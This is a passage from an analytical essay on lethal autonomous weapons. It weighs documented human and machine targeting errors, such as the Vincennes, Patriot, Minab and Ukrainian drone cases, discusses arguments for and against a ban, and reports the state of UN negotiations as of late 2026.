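The soldier and machine together are twenty times safer for civilians than the machine alone, but they let almost twice as many dangerous targets go. If the soldier instead approves whatever the machine suggests, the error rates return to the machine's own 2% and 10%. The test therefore has to use real operators working at a wartime pace, because people who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would in battle.

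### How often soldiers get it wrong

Heller argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics who doubt machines can follow the laws of war compare them with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller says that decades of psychological research show that no such person exists. He thinks machines will eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers ever will.

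Some of this research is directly about recognizing targets. A tank gunner has to identify vehicles while operating the gun and listening to the commander, and even a small second task makes identification less accurate. Gunners also expect to see the enemy, so they are more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as enemy than as friendly. In experiments that Trabucco and Heller cite, people who had a gun to use were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. A soldier watching the women with the sickles would probably be holding a gun, and so might be more likely to see the sickles as guns.

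Trabucco and Heller's statistics are less useful than the experiments. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 Bradley and Abrams armoured vehicles that the United States lost. These shares are high partly because the Iraqi army destroyed only eight of the vehicles, and they don't measure how often American gunners misjudged the vehicles they looked at. Trabucco and Heller's claim that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war can't be right as it stands, because the United Nations attributed most of those casualties to the Taliban and other insurgents. The figure is more plausible as a share of the casualties that American or allied forces caused.

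Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 survey in which a US Army mental health team anonymously questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated civilians by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. If a comrade injured or killed an innocent civilian, 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report it. Very angry respondents were about twice as likely as the others to say they had mistreated civilians.

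These figures are alarming, and the true ones may be worse because people tend to play down their own misconduct. But the survey covers one kind of war at one of its worst moments, and it doesn't measure how often soldiers shot the wrong person. An autonomous missile can't abuse prisoners, but that gives it no advantage over an artillery shell. The survey is good evidence that anger makes soldiers dangerous to civilians they meet face to face, but it helps much less in deciding whether a person or a program should choose which vehicles to strike from the air.

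Heller's complaint also applies to defenders of autonomous weapons when they compare real soldiers with machines that nobody has built. The few figures on real machines are less favorable. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that the Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Image recognition has improved since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed, but these figures at least compare people and machines on the same kind of task.

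An experimental US Air Force targeting program did even worse in 2021. It was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. An Air Force general called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. This kind of error undermines one of Arkin's best arguments, that a robot is free to hold its fire when it is uncertain, because a robot that is highly confident even when it is wrong will rarely hold its fire.

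### An airliner and two friendly jets

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. They radioed warnings and got no answer. About seven minutes after takeoff, the captain ordered them to fire, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's computers had recorded that the aircraft was climbing and broadcasting a civilian code. Investigators blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel, as O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*.

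Here the machine had better information than the people, who misread it. The case also disproves MacIntosh's claim that anything above an aircraft carrier is an enemy, at least if the claim is applied to warships in general. The airliner was on an ordinary commercial route over a narrow stretch of sea, and a gun that treated everything near the ship as hostile would have shot it down too.

MacIntosh's gun might still have spared the airliner, because it gives lower priority to anything that identifies itself as civilian, as the airliner did by transponder. But nobody on board answered the radio, so a program that treated radio silence as a refusal would have ranked the airliner as a threat. Navies also have reason to distrust the civilian code, since an enemy fighter can broadcast it. Whether the machine would have done better than the captain therefore depends on choices its programmers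 and the crew would have made beforehand.

The opposite mistake happened twice in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 23, the computer of an American Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The jet did not respond to the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide and approved the shot, which killed both airmen. On April 2, Patriot computers showed an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and a battery shot it down, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer had ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched at once.

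A Pentagon advisory board reported in 2005 that the Patriot missile system's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently with success, and hit two friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate a reliable error rate, but it would be hard to call two hits on friendly aircraft in eleven engagements a good record.

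The Vincennes crew overrode correct data, while the Patriot crews accepted incorrect data. Giving the machine the final decision would have helped on the Vincennes but changed little at the Patriot batteries. Requiring the crew and the machine to agree before firing might have prevented all three shootdowns, if the crews had really checked the data. But that rule is dangerous when a missile will arrive in twenty seconds.

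### Drones that find their own targets

In 2021, many newspapers reported that a drone had hunted down people in Libya without human orders. Their source was a report by a UN panel of experts about fighting in March 2020. The panel wrote that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, and that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

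But the panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that the drone's autonomous mode was on at the time. It wrote that the drones had "remotely engaged" the convoys, which suggests an operator was involved. The head of STM, the drone's Turkish maker, said it can't select and attack a target unless an operator presses a button. Heller lists Libya among the places where forces have used weapons "with a fully autonomous mode", which does not mean that the mode was switched on. The incident provides no evidence about how well the drone chooses targets.

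The evidence from Ukraine is better, though much of it comes from people with a commercial or military interest in the claims. Later reports have superseded the finding by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies that there were no fully autonomous systems there. Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (June 2026) reproduced a New Scientist interview with a Ukrainian drone-maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that ten of his drones had killed Russian soldiers in a single test two years earlier. By his account, they flew three to five kilometres towards the front and then searched for targets and attacked them, with no radio or video link.

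Kokhanovskyy said that "everything it sees will be killed". He meant this as praise, but it describes a weapon that does not distinguish soldiers who are fighting from those who are wounded or surrendering. The people who launched the drones had decided that everyone in that strip of land was a target. Since the drones sent back no video, their mistakes would have been hard to count.

The first well-documented civilian deaths followed on July 6, 2026, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarizes a New York Times investigation based on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Russian operators sent a drone towards a gas station, and its software was meant to pick the exact target from the types of object it could recognize, such as propane tanks. The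 drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit its wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drones had no antennas for remote control, one sign that they operated autonomously.

The drone crashed on its way to a propane tank at a gas station in a city. It apparently didn't mistake a person or a house for the tank. If it had flown perfectly, it would have blown up the tank, which could have killed more people. The operators chose that target, and better recognition software would only have helped the drone hit it more accurately. We can therefore learn something from the accident about the drone's navigation and a good deal about its operators, but almost nothing about whether machines choose lawful targets better than people.

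The most impressive Ukrainian figures measure how often drones hit their targets. Soldiers and manufacturers told the Center for Strategic and International Studies that automatic guidance in the last part of the flight raises a small drone's hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder. A target that would have taken eight or nine drones can then be hit with one or two. A person usually picks the target before the guidance takes over, so the improvement comes from getting past jamming and needing less skill from the pilot. Having fewer drones miss and land elsewhere helps civilians, but only when the pilot has picked the right target.

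In September 2026, Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that supports weapons developers, published the results of a trial with the defence ministry. RBC-Ukraine reported that each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving target from more than 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each manufacturer had three attempts and needed two hits, and six of the seven passed. A drone that hits half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The trial did not require drones to reject any targets.

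Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, estimated to Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in massive offensives against targets that aren't hidden. To avoid hitting civilians, his company leaves the final decision to an operator. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times also leaves that decision to an operator.

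The newest drones search much larger areas. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, cites an analyst who says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough target area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. The analysts say the drones are accurate but give no error rates. The rate of wrongful attacks matters especially for these drones because supply trucks look much like civilian trucks. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error on the way could cause a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself to threaten civilians or friendly forces.

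Even a low error rate may not last, because the enemy adapts. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. A drone that performed well in spring tests might perform badly by autumn. Camouflage fools people too, but they can often guess that a strange pile of plastic is hiding something.

### When people approve a machine's choice

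Israel's use of AI in Gaza and the American strike on a school in Iran often come up in arguments about killer robots. People approved the attacks in both cases, so both are tests of whether human approval catches mistakes. This matters a great deal to O'Connell and Asaro, who want a human in the loop.

In April 2024, the magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a program called Lavender. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army had approved its use after a sample check found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm the target was a man. If the 90% figure is right, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking the target's sex would miss most of those errors. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants.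 It described its system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is accurate, the army got almost none of the benefit of having a human in the loop. But the army chose how fast the officers had to work. They might have caught many of the program's mistakes if they had been given an hour per target and permission to reject any they doubted.

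The Iranian case has a clearer record. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while UN and Iranian officials had earlier counted at least 168 dead. The missiles hit where the military had aimed them. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval compound, and the American target database still listed it as a military site.

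An analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them with a tool not connected to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. Commanders can also ask for a separate check of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

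The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalize targets, and that cuts in civilian-protection staff had contributed to the error. They also said that some personnel at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, especially Palantir's Maven system, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir denies that its software was to blame. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the company says that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows Maven caused the error.

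Palantir may be right that Maven worked as designed. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not show that AI chose the school by itself, and the head of US Central Command says humans kept the final authority. But people can rely too heavily on software even when it works correctly. Nobody will check how old the data is if officers assume the program does it and the program's maker assumes the officers do.

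In Minab, the person and the machine also made related mistakes, because both depended on the same database. A second approval based on that database could not make the strike much safer. For the same reason, letting Maven launch the missiles without human approval would not have saved the school. Either an autonomous weapon or an officer might have recognized the playground from a current camera image.

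Human approval does sometimes prevent mistakes. In 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because intelligence indicated it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to a CNN report summarized in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source said the false report "almost started a war". These officials had only one ship to consider, whereas officers on the first day of the Iran war had more than 1,000 targets.

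Better machine vision can also lead people to attack someone they would otherwise have missed. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven spotted a vehicle that the American observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in an attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that a survivor said he and his two friends were farm labourers on their way home. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging what it was doing there.

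Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The findings can't show that Maven caused harm either, because the United States had loosened its rules for strikes there earlier that year. But armies that expect AI to protect civilians should be able to give an example of a place where it has done so.

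Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine decides. The choice of who decides can also lead to deaths, though. But without such checks, nobody could compare how well people and machines choose targets, and the whole argument depends on that comparison. Shortly before the war, the Pentagon cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to a Politico report cited by Military Times.

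### At sea, in the trenches and in cities

Where an autonomous weapon is used can matter more than how accurate it is. Suppose a weapon classifies 99 people in 100 correctly and attacks everyone it classifies as a fighter. In a stretch of trenches with 990 fighters and ten civilians, it would attack, on average, about 980 fighters and 0.1 civilians. In a city district with ten fighters and 990 civilians, it would attack about ten of each.

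A soldier who was right only 95% of the time would attack about 50 civilians in the same district. So a machine can be much better than a soldier at choosing targets and still kill one civilian for every fighter. In that case, it is probably right to send neither.

The case for machines is strongest for shooting down missiles on the open sea. There are few civilians to confuse with the enemy, a missile differs from an airliner in speed, size and flight path, and people perform worst when they have only seconds to act. The case is weaker for shooting down aircraft. A Patriot can mistake a Tornado for a missile, so its crew must keep track of friendly aircraft, and a ship's crew in a busy strait must treat airliners as normal traffic. Crews can do that work before an attack, when they have time, by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode and what it must not attack.

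Trench lines also contain few civilians, so the errors that matter most involve wounded or surrendering soldiers, medics, and the army's own troops. Neither the Brave1 trial nor the hit rates from Ukraine measure these errors. According to President Zelensky, Russian soldiers have already surrendered to machines, at a position that Ukraine captured in 2026 with only drones and ground robots. In a similar operation in 2024, people controlled the robots remotely and could see whom they were dealing with. An autonomous drone may already be a better choice than a pilot against tanks in the open under heavy jamming, but nobody has published figures that would justify saying the same about attacks on individual soldiers.

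In cities, the machine has to work out what people are doing, and a small error rate can produce as many civilian victims as fighters. The evidence doesn't suggest that any current weapon can do this better than a careful person with time to look. As Minab showed, however, armies don't always give people that time, and people who rely on an old database can be as dangerous as a machine that does.

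A machine could be more useful in a city if its job were to stop attacks. Some targeting experts want software to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send anything odd to a person for review. The school in Minab had its own website, which such a check might have found. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons to disqualify it. Such a program would draw on different information from the officer's, and although it can also make mistakes, they would mostly delay attacks.

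## Whether rare justified uses tell against a general ban

Suppose the commander in the jamming case is right that the autonomous weapon is her least harmful option. If a treaty bans the weapon, she has to send the crewed aircraft, and two more villagers die. Anyone who supports a ban has to accept that this could happen.

But the treaty also applies to every other commander who believes they are in her position. Some of them have misread the situation, some trust a bad test report, and some want an excuse. A ban could be right if these commanders would do more harm with the weapon than she would prevent with it.

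### What a law has to allow for

The philosopher Jeff McMahan separates the morality of war from the laws of war. In *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004) he argues that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause generally have no moral right to kill the soldiers who resist them. He still wants the law to treat both sides alike, because nearly all soldiers believe their side is in the right and would claim any extra rights the law gave to the just side.

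McMahan makes a similar point about civilians. In 1954, executives of the United Fruit Company helped persuade the US government to organize a coup in Guatemala, whose government had taken some of the company's land. McMahan thinks it could have been morally permissible to attack the executives if that would have prevented the coup. But he would keep the legal rule against attacking civilians, because soldiers who could decide for themselves which civilians deserved to be attacked would kill many who didn't.

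MacIntosh could accept all this, because he is asking what a commander should do, while McMahan is asking what the law should say. The answers can differ, depending on how often people misjudge whether using such a weapon is justified.

In a hypothetical example, commanders would use an autonomous weapon against people on 100 occasions if the law let them. On each of ten occasions, the weapon saves eight lives compared with the best alternative, and on each of the other 90 it leads to one more death. Permitting the weapon therefore saves 80 lives but leads to 90 more deaths, so a ban is slightly better.

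A ban with an exception for emergencies might do better than either a ban without exceptions or no ban. Suppose that 10 of 100 cases are real emergencies, and that using the weapon saves eight lives in each of those but loses one life in each of the others. If commanders use the exception in nine of the real emergencies and mistakenly in 30 of the other cases, it saves 72 lives and loses 30. If they misjudge 80 of the other cases, it loses more lives than it saves. And if each emergency involves only three lives, the exception saves 27, so even 30 mistakes are too many.

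Nobody knows how often using a lethal autonomous weapon would be justified. This is a reason to prefer a rule that depends on something easy to observe, such as whether the weapon shoots at missiles or at people, over a rule under which each commander must judge whether her case is an emergency.

### The ticking bomb

Heyns compares killing by machine to torture, which he thinks is always wrong. The philosopher Henry Shue also thinks torture should be illegal, but he doesn't hold that it is wrong in every imaginable case. In his article *Torture* (1978), he grants that it could be permissible to torture a fanatic who has hidden a nuclear bomb in Paris, if there were no other way to find it. But he warns that "artificial cases make bad ethics". In this one, we have to assume that the police have the right man, that he will tell the truth in time, and that they will never torture anyone else.

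Shue would keep torture illegal without exception. An official who faced a real ticking-bomb case would have to break the law and then justify the act to a court, which could be lenient. In *Torture in Dreamland* (2006), he adds that the ticking-bomb story leaves out the institution behind the torturer. Breaking a determined fanatic quickly takes skill, which people acquire through training and practice. A government that wants to be ready for the one bomb has to employ torturers permanently, and it will use them in other cases too.

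This point about preparation applies even more clearly to autonomous weapons. A country can't improvise one when guns start shelling a town, because engineers must already have built and tested it and units must have trained with it. Once a battalion has the weapon, its commanders are likely to use it outside such emergencies too.

Shue's remedy works less well for autonomous weapons, though. An official needs very little equipment to break a law against torture, but if a ban on autonomous weapons succeeds, a commander has no such weapon to use. The ban would also prevent the justified uses, and leniency afterwards could not correct this.

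Torture also differs from most killing in war in that its victim is defenceless, a fact central to Shue's original objection. The parallel with torture is closest when a machine kills someone who is wounded or trying to surrender. It does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Navies use such guns against a recurring danger, so the case for allowing them doesn't rest on a rare emergency.

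### How much the ideal cases prove

Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that defences of autonomous weapons rest on idealized cases. Many of MacIntosh's cases are open to this criticism. His commander has nearly perfect judgment when she activates the weapon, one of his battlefields contains only enemies who deserve to die, and in the trauma case everyone agrees that the killing is necessary.

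Ideal cases can refute the claim that using lethal autonomous weapons is always wrong, but they are a poor guide to what a treaty should say, because the treaty will apply in places where their assumptions are false. Opponents of the weapons also rely on idealized assumptions, as Heller's complaint about idealized soldiers shows, and a supporter of a ban who assumes every state will obey it makes the same mistake.

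One way to judge a case is to drop an assumption and see whether the answer changes. In the jamming case, adding a 10% chance that the weapon would kill thirty villagers made the crewed aircraft the better choice. The case of missiles flying at a ship depends much less on its assumptions. Even if the gun can miss, the crew is tired and the captain is a mediocre judge of risk, switching on automatic mode may still be the only way to save the ship.

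### Easier wars and wider spread

Heyns feared that a government with no soldiers at risk would go to war more readily. Wood replies that autonomous weapons can also offer an alternative to war. For instance, a state under rocket fire from across a border might send a few machines to destroy the launchers instead of invading.

Autonomous weapons could replace some wars with limited strikes but also add attacks, so their overall effect depends on how many of each. Suppose an invasion would kill 1,000 people and a limited strike kills 50. Replacing the invasion with a strike saves 950 lives. If having the weapon also leads governments to make 19 strikes they would not otherwise have made, those strikes kill 950 people and cancel the benefit. A limited strike can also start a war, because the country it hits decides how to respond.

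Much of this argument also applies to remote-controlled drones. Autonomy mainly increases the number of weapons an army can use, so the army could keep up a campaign that would otherwise exhaust its drone crews. Heyns's worry is therefore more serious for long campaigns than for a single strike, the case that Wood's reply fits best.

The weapons may also spread to people with worse aims than the state that first used them. Individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons, according to Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI (Mother Jones, *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations*, 2026). The ICRC warns that police and other security forces could take weapons designed for use against soldiers and use them against the public.

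Sudan shows how fast cheap drones can spread. According to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties there in the first half of 2026. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure doesn't show how many, or whether autonomy made the strikes worse. It is therefore better evidence that weapons spread beyond careful users than that machines choose targets badly.

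A ban on state use wouldn't stop someone from fitting a camera and a small computer to a hobby drone. It could still slow the spread of autonomous weapons, because armies pay for the development and testing that make a design reliable, and each attack may leave wreckage for others to copy. A commander who counts only the lives at stake in her own battle leaves out the people these weapons may kill later as they spread. Her one attack may add very little to that danger, but a government that equips its whole army adds much more.

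### Obeying a ban that others ignore

One objection is that a ban restrains only those who obey it, so a country that gives up autonomous weapons could face an invader who has kept them. The ban on anti-personnel mines has already run into this problem. Russia never joined it, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia decided to leave.

Cheating would also be easy to hide, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference can be a software setting that an army could change on the first day of a war. A treaty could require armies to keep logs of each attack, but a government that planned to cheat would be unlikely to hand over accurate ones.

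People break every law of war, and this alone is no reason to repeal any of them. A state that refuses to torture prisoners is usually at little disadvantage against an enemy that does. Giving up autonomous weapons could put it at a much greater disadvantage if the enemy can jam its drones and has thousands of its own that don't need a communications link.

How much a ban would disadvantage a state that obeys it depends on what the ban covers. If the state may still shoot down drones and missiles automatically, it can defend itself against much of what a cheating enemy sends. It would still be at a disadvantage when attacking troops under heavy jamming, which could decide a battle, so a government has to weigh the danger to its own citizens before it signs. The objection is therefore strong against a ban on all autonomous weapons, but weaker against one that exempts defences.

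### Two narrower rules

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose such a rule in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They want a person to be able to stop a malfunction from becoming a disaster, to answer for the attack, and to make the moral decision behind it. By default, a person would have to choose each target, if necessary from a list that software suggests. States could agree on exceptions, mainly for defensive weapons aimed at objects. These weapons could fire by themselves under a supervisor who could override them.

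The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would instead prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and all those that target people. Its August 2026 working paper proposes to ban any that can be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in some other way. The rest could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, which would rule out a bus that happens to be carrying soldiers.

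Since 2021, the Red Cross has also asked for limits on how long such weapons operate, over what area and in what situations, preferably where there are no civilians. It wants a person to be able to step in and switch the weapon off. Cordula Droege, a senior lawyer at the organization, says in The News' *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* that the aim is to set red lines, not to ban every autonomous weapon.

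The two rules treat most of MacIntosh's cases alike:

| MacIntosh's case | Would Amoroso and Tamburrini permit it? | Would the ICRC permit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A carrier's gun fires at incoming missiles | Yes, with a supervisor who can override it | Yes |
| The same gun fires at any aircraft that doesn't identify itself as civilian | Unclear, because the aircraft may have a crew | Only if it can recognize military aircraft |
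| Several operators launch drones at one target that a person has chosen | Yes | Yes, because the drones don't select the target |
| A weapon that nobody can recall hunts for tanks | No | No, because nobody could switch it off |
| A robot learns to make moral decisions in live combat | No | No, if it targets people or is unpredictable |
| A metal detector picks out armed people to shoot | No | No |
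| A weapon guards a remote power installation against intruders | No | No |
| A sentry defends a village that ISIL is about to overrun | No | No |
| A doomsday machine launches at coordinates chosen years earlier | No, because a machine starts the attack | Unclear, because people chose the targets |

A duty to use an autonomous weapon is easiest to defend in the missile case, and neither rule would prohibit that use. Clubic's *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* cites Laurent Gisel, head of the Red Cross's legal unit on weapons, as saying that warships' anti-missile systems have operated on their own for decades, far from civilians, and comply with the laws of war.

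The doomsday machine may not count as an autonomous weapon. People chose its targets, which seems to put it outside the category as the chair of the Geneva talks explained it. If those targets are cities, though, the ban on attacking civilians already applies.

Either rule would mainly harm the village. The sentry aims at people, so neither proposal would let an army supply it, even if the villagers would otherwise die. A defender of the ban has to argue that if armies could deploy such sentries, they would kill more people at checkpoints, fences and borders than the sentries would save in villages. That is plausible, because villages with no other defence are much rarer than fences, but nobody has measured it.

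In the jamming case, the weapon's status under the Red Cross rule depends on what engineers design it to recognize. A weapon that recognizes gunners is illegal under the rule. One that recognizes artillery pieces targets a military objective by nature, although the explosion would kill the same six gunners. It would still conflict with the preference for places without civilians, because the guns stand at the edge of a village. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably forbid both versions, because the commander is attacking and no person would choose the target.

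Someone who objects to death by machine may find it odd that the gunners' deaths are acceptable if the weapon was targeting their gun. Heyns's complaint that nobody thought about the individuals applies just as strongly in that case. The distinction between targeting objects and targeting people makes more sense as a way to prevent mistakes. An artillery piece stays a military object whatever its crew is doing, while a soldier can stop being a lawful target at any moment by surrendering. The rule doesn't prevent every such mistake, since a gunner who surrenders may still be standing beside his gun.

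### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal that all the others support.

A group of government experts on autonomous weapons met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a non-binding report on September 4, 2026. The group's chair listed its contents a week later at a preparatory meeting for the review conference in November. According to the automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), the agreed elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law applies, require human judgment and control to comply with it, and cover accountability and ways to reduce risk throughout a weapon's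 life.

It is weaker than the draft that most delegations had worked on. Human Rights Watch writes that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on removing references to ethical considerations and to the weapons being predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarizes a Washington Post investigation, adds that the two delegations removed a requirement that humans review AI-identified targets before an attack. That requirement was the closest the draft came to Asaro's principle.

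Even the remaining words mean different things to different people. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase. On that reading, a commander who sets a weapon's limits before launch may have exercised enough control and judgment, as Schmitt and Thurnher would say.

The review conference opened on November 16 and ended early on November 21. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted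 binding rules fairly soon. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as his deadline.

They got less than that. The experts have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument, and Anews reports that they will also recommend whether it should be binding. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". He said the experts' work will clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

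Russia resisted most openly. It delayed the agenda on the first day, and it had told the preparatory meeting that it saw "big advantages" in the weapons and no convincing argument for new restrictions. The Russian delegate echoed Arkin's hope that the weapons would reduce harm, but gave no evidence. The United States suggested spending five years on voluntary guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Israel also opposed binding rules, and Clubic reports that India and South Korea supported the opponents.

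Press reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules. IBTimes UK, citing the American broadcaster NPR, lists them among the countries demanding a timetable for such rules. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, citing The Guardian, lists them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. France's statement in September could explain the discrepancy. Its delegate said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, but offered to accept whatever could win consensus.

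A 2023 Defense Department directive sets American policy. It doesn't forbid autonomous weapons but requires that people be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the department had not released it by late September, IANS reports. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

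The Pentagon's experience with its guidance on responsible AI suggests that rules without legal force can be easy to neglect, even inside the department that wrote them. A congressional watchdog asked officials on ten military AI projects about six principles from a 2021 department memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Most teams had taken at least initial steps, and some projects were at an early stage. The sample was also small, at ten projects out of more than 300.

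The United States and China may have reached their own understanding. Antena 3 reports that American diplomats in Geneva said Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons when they met that week. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks included this. "Involved" could mean anything from approving each target to switching the weapon on, so both governments could keep such a promise and still use every weapon MacIntosh defends.

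States that want a treaty sooner could turn to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee voted in favor of negotiating an instrument. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, according to Clubic. The majority could write its own treaty, as supporters of a ban on cluster munitions did outside the convention in 2008. That treaty would bind only the states that joined, which would probably not include the United States or Russia, whose armies have some of the most advanced autonomous weapons.
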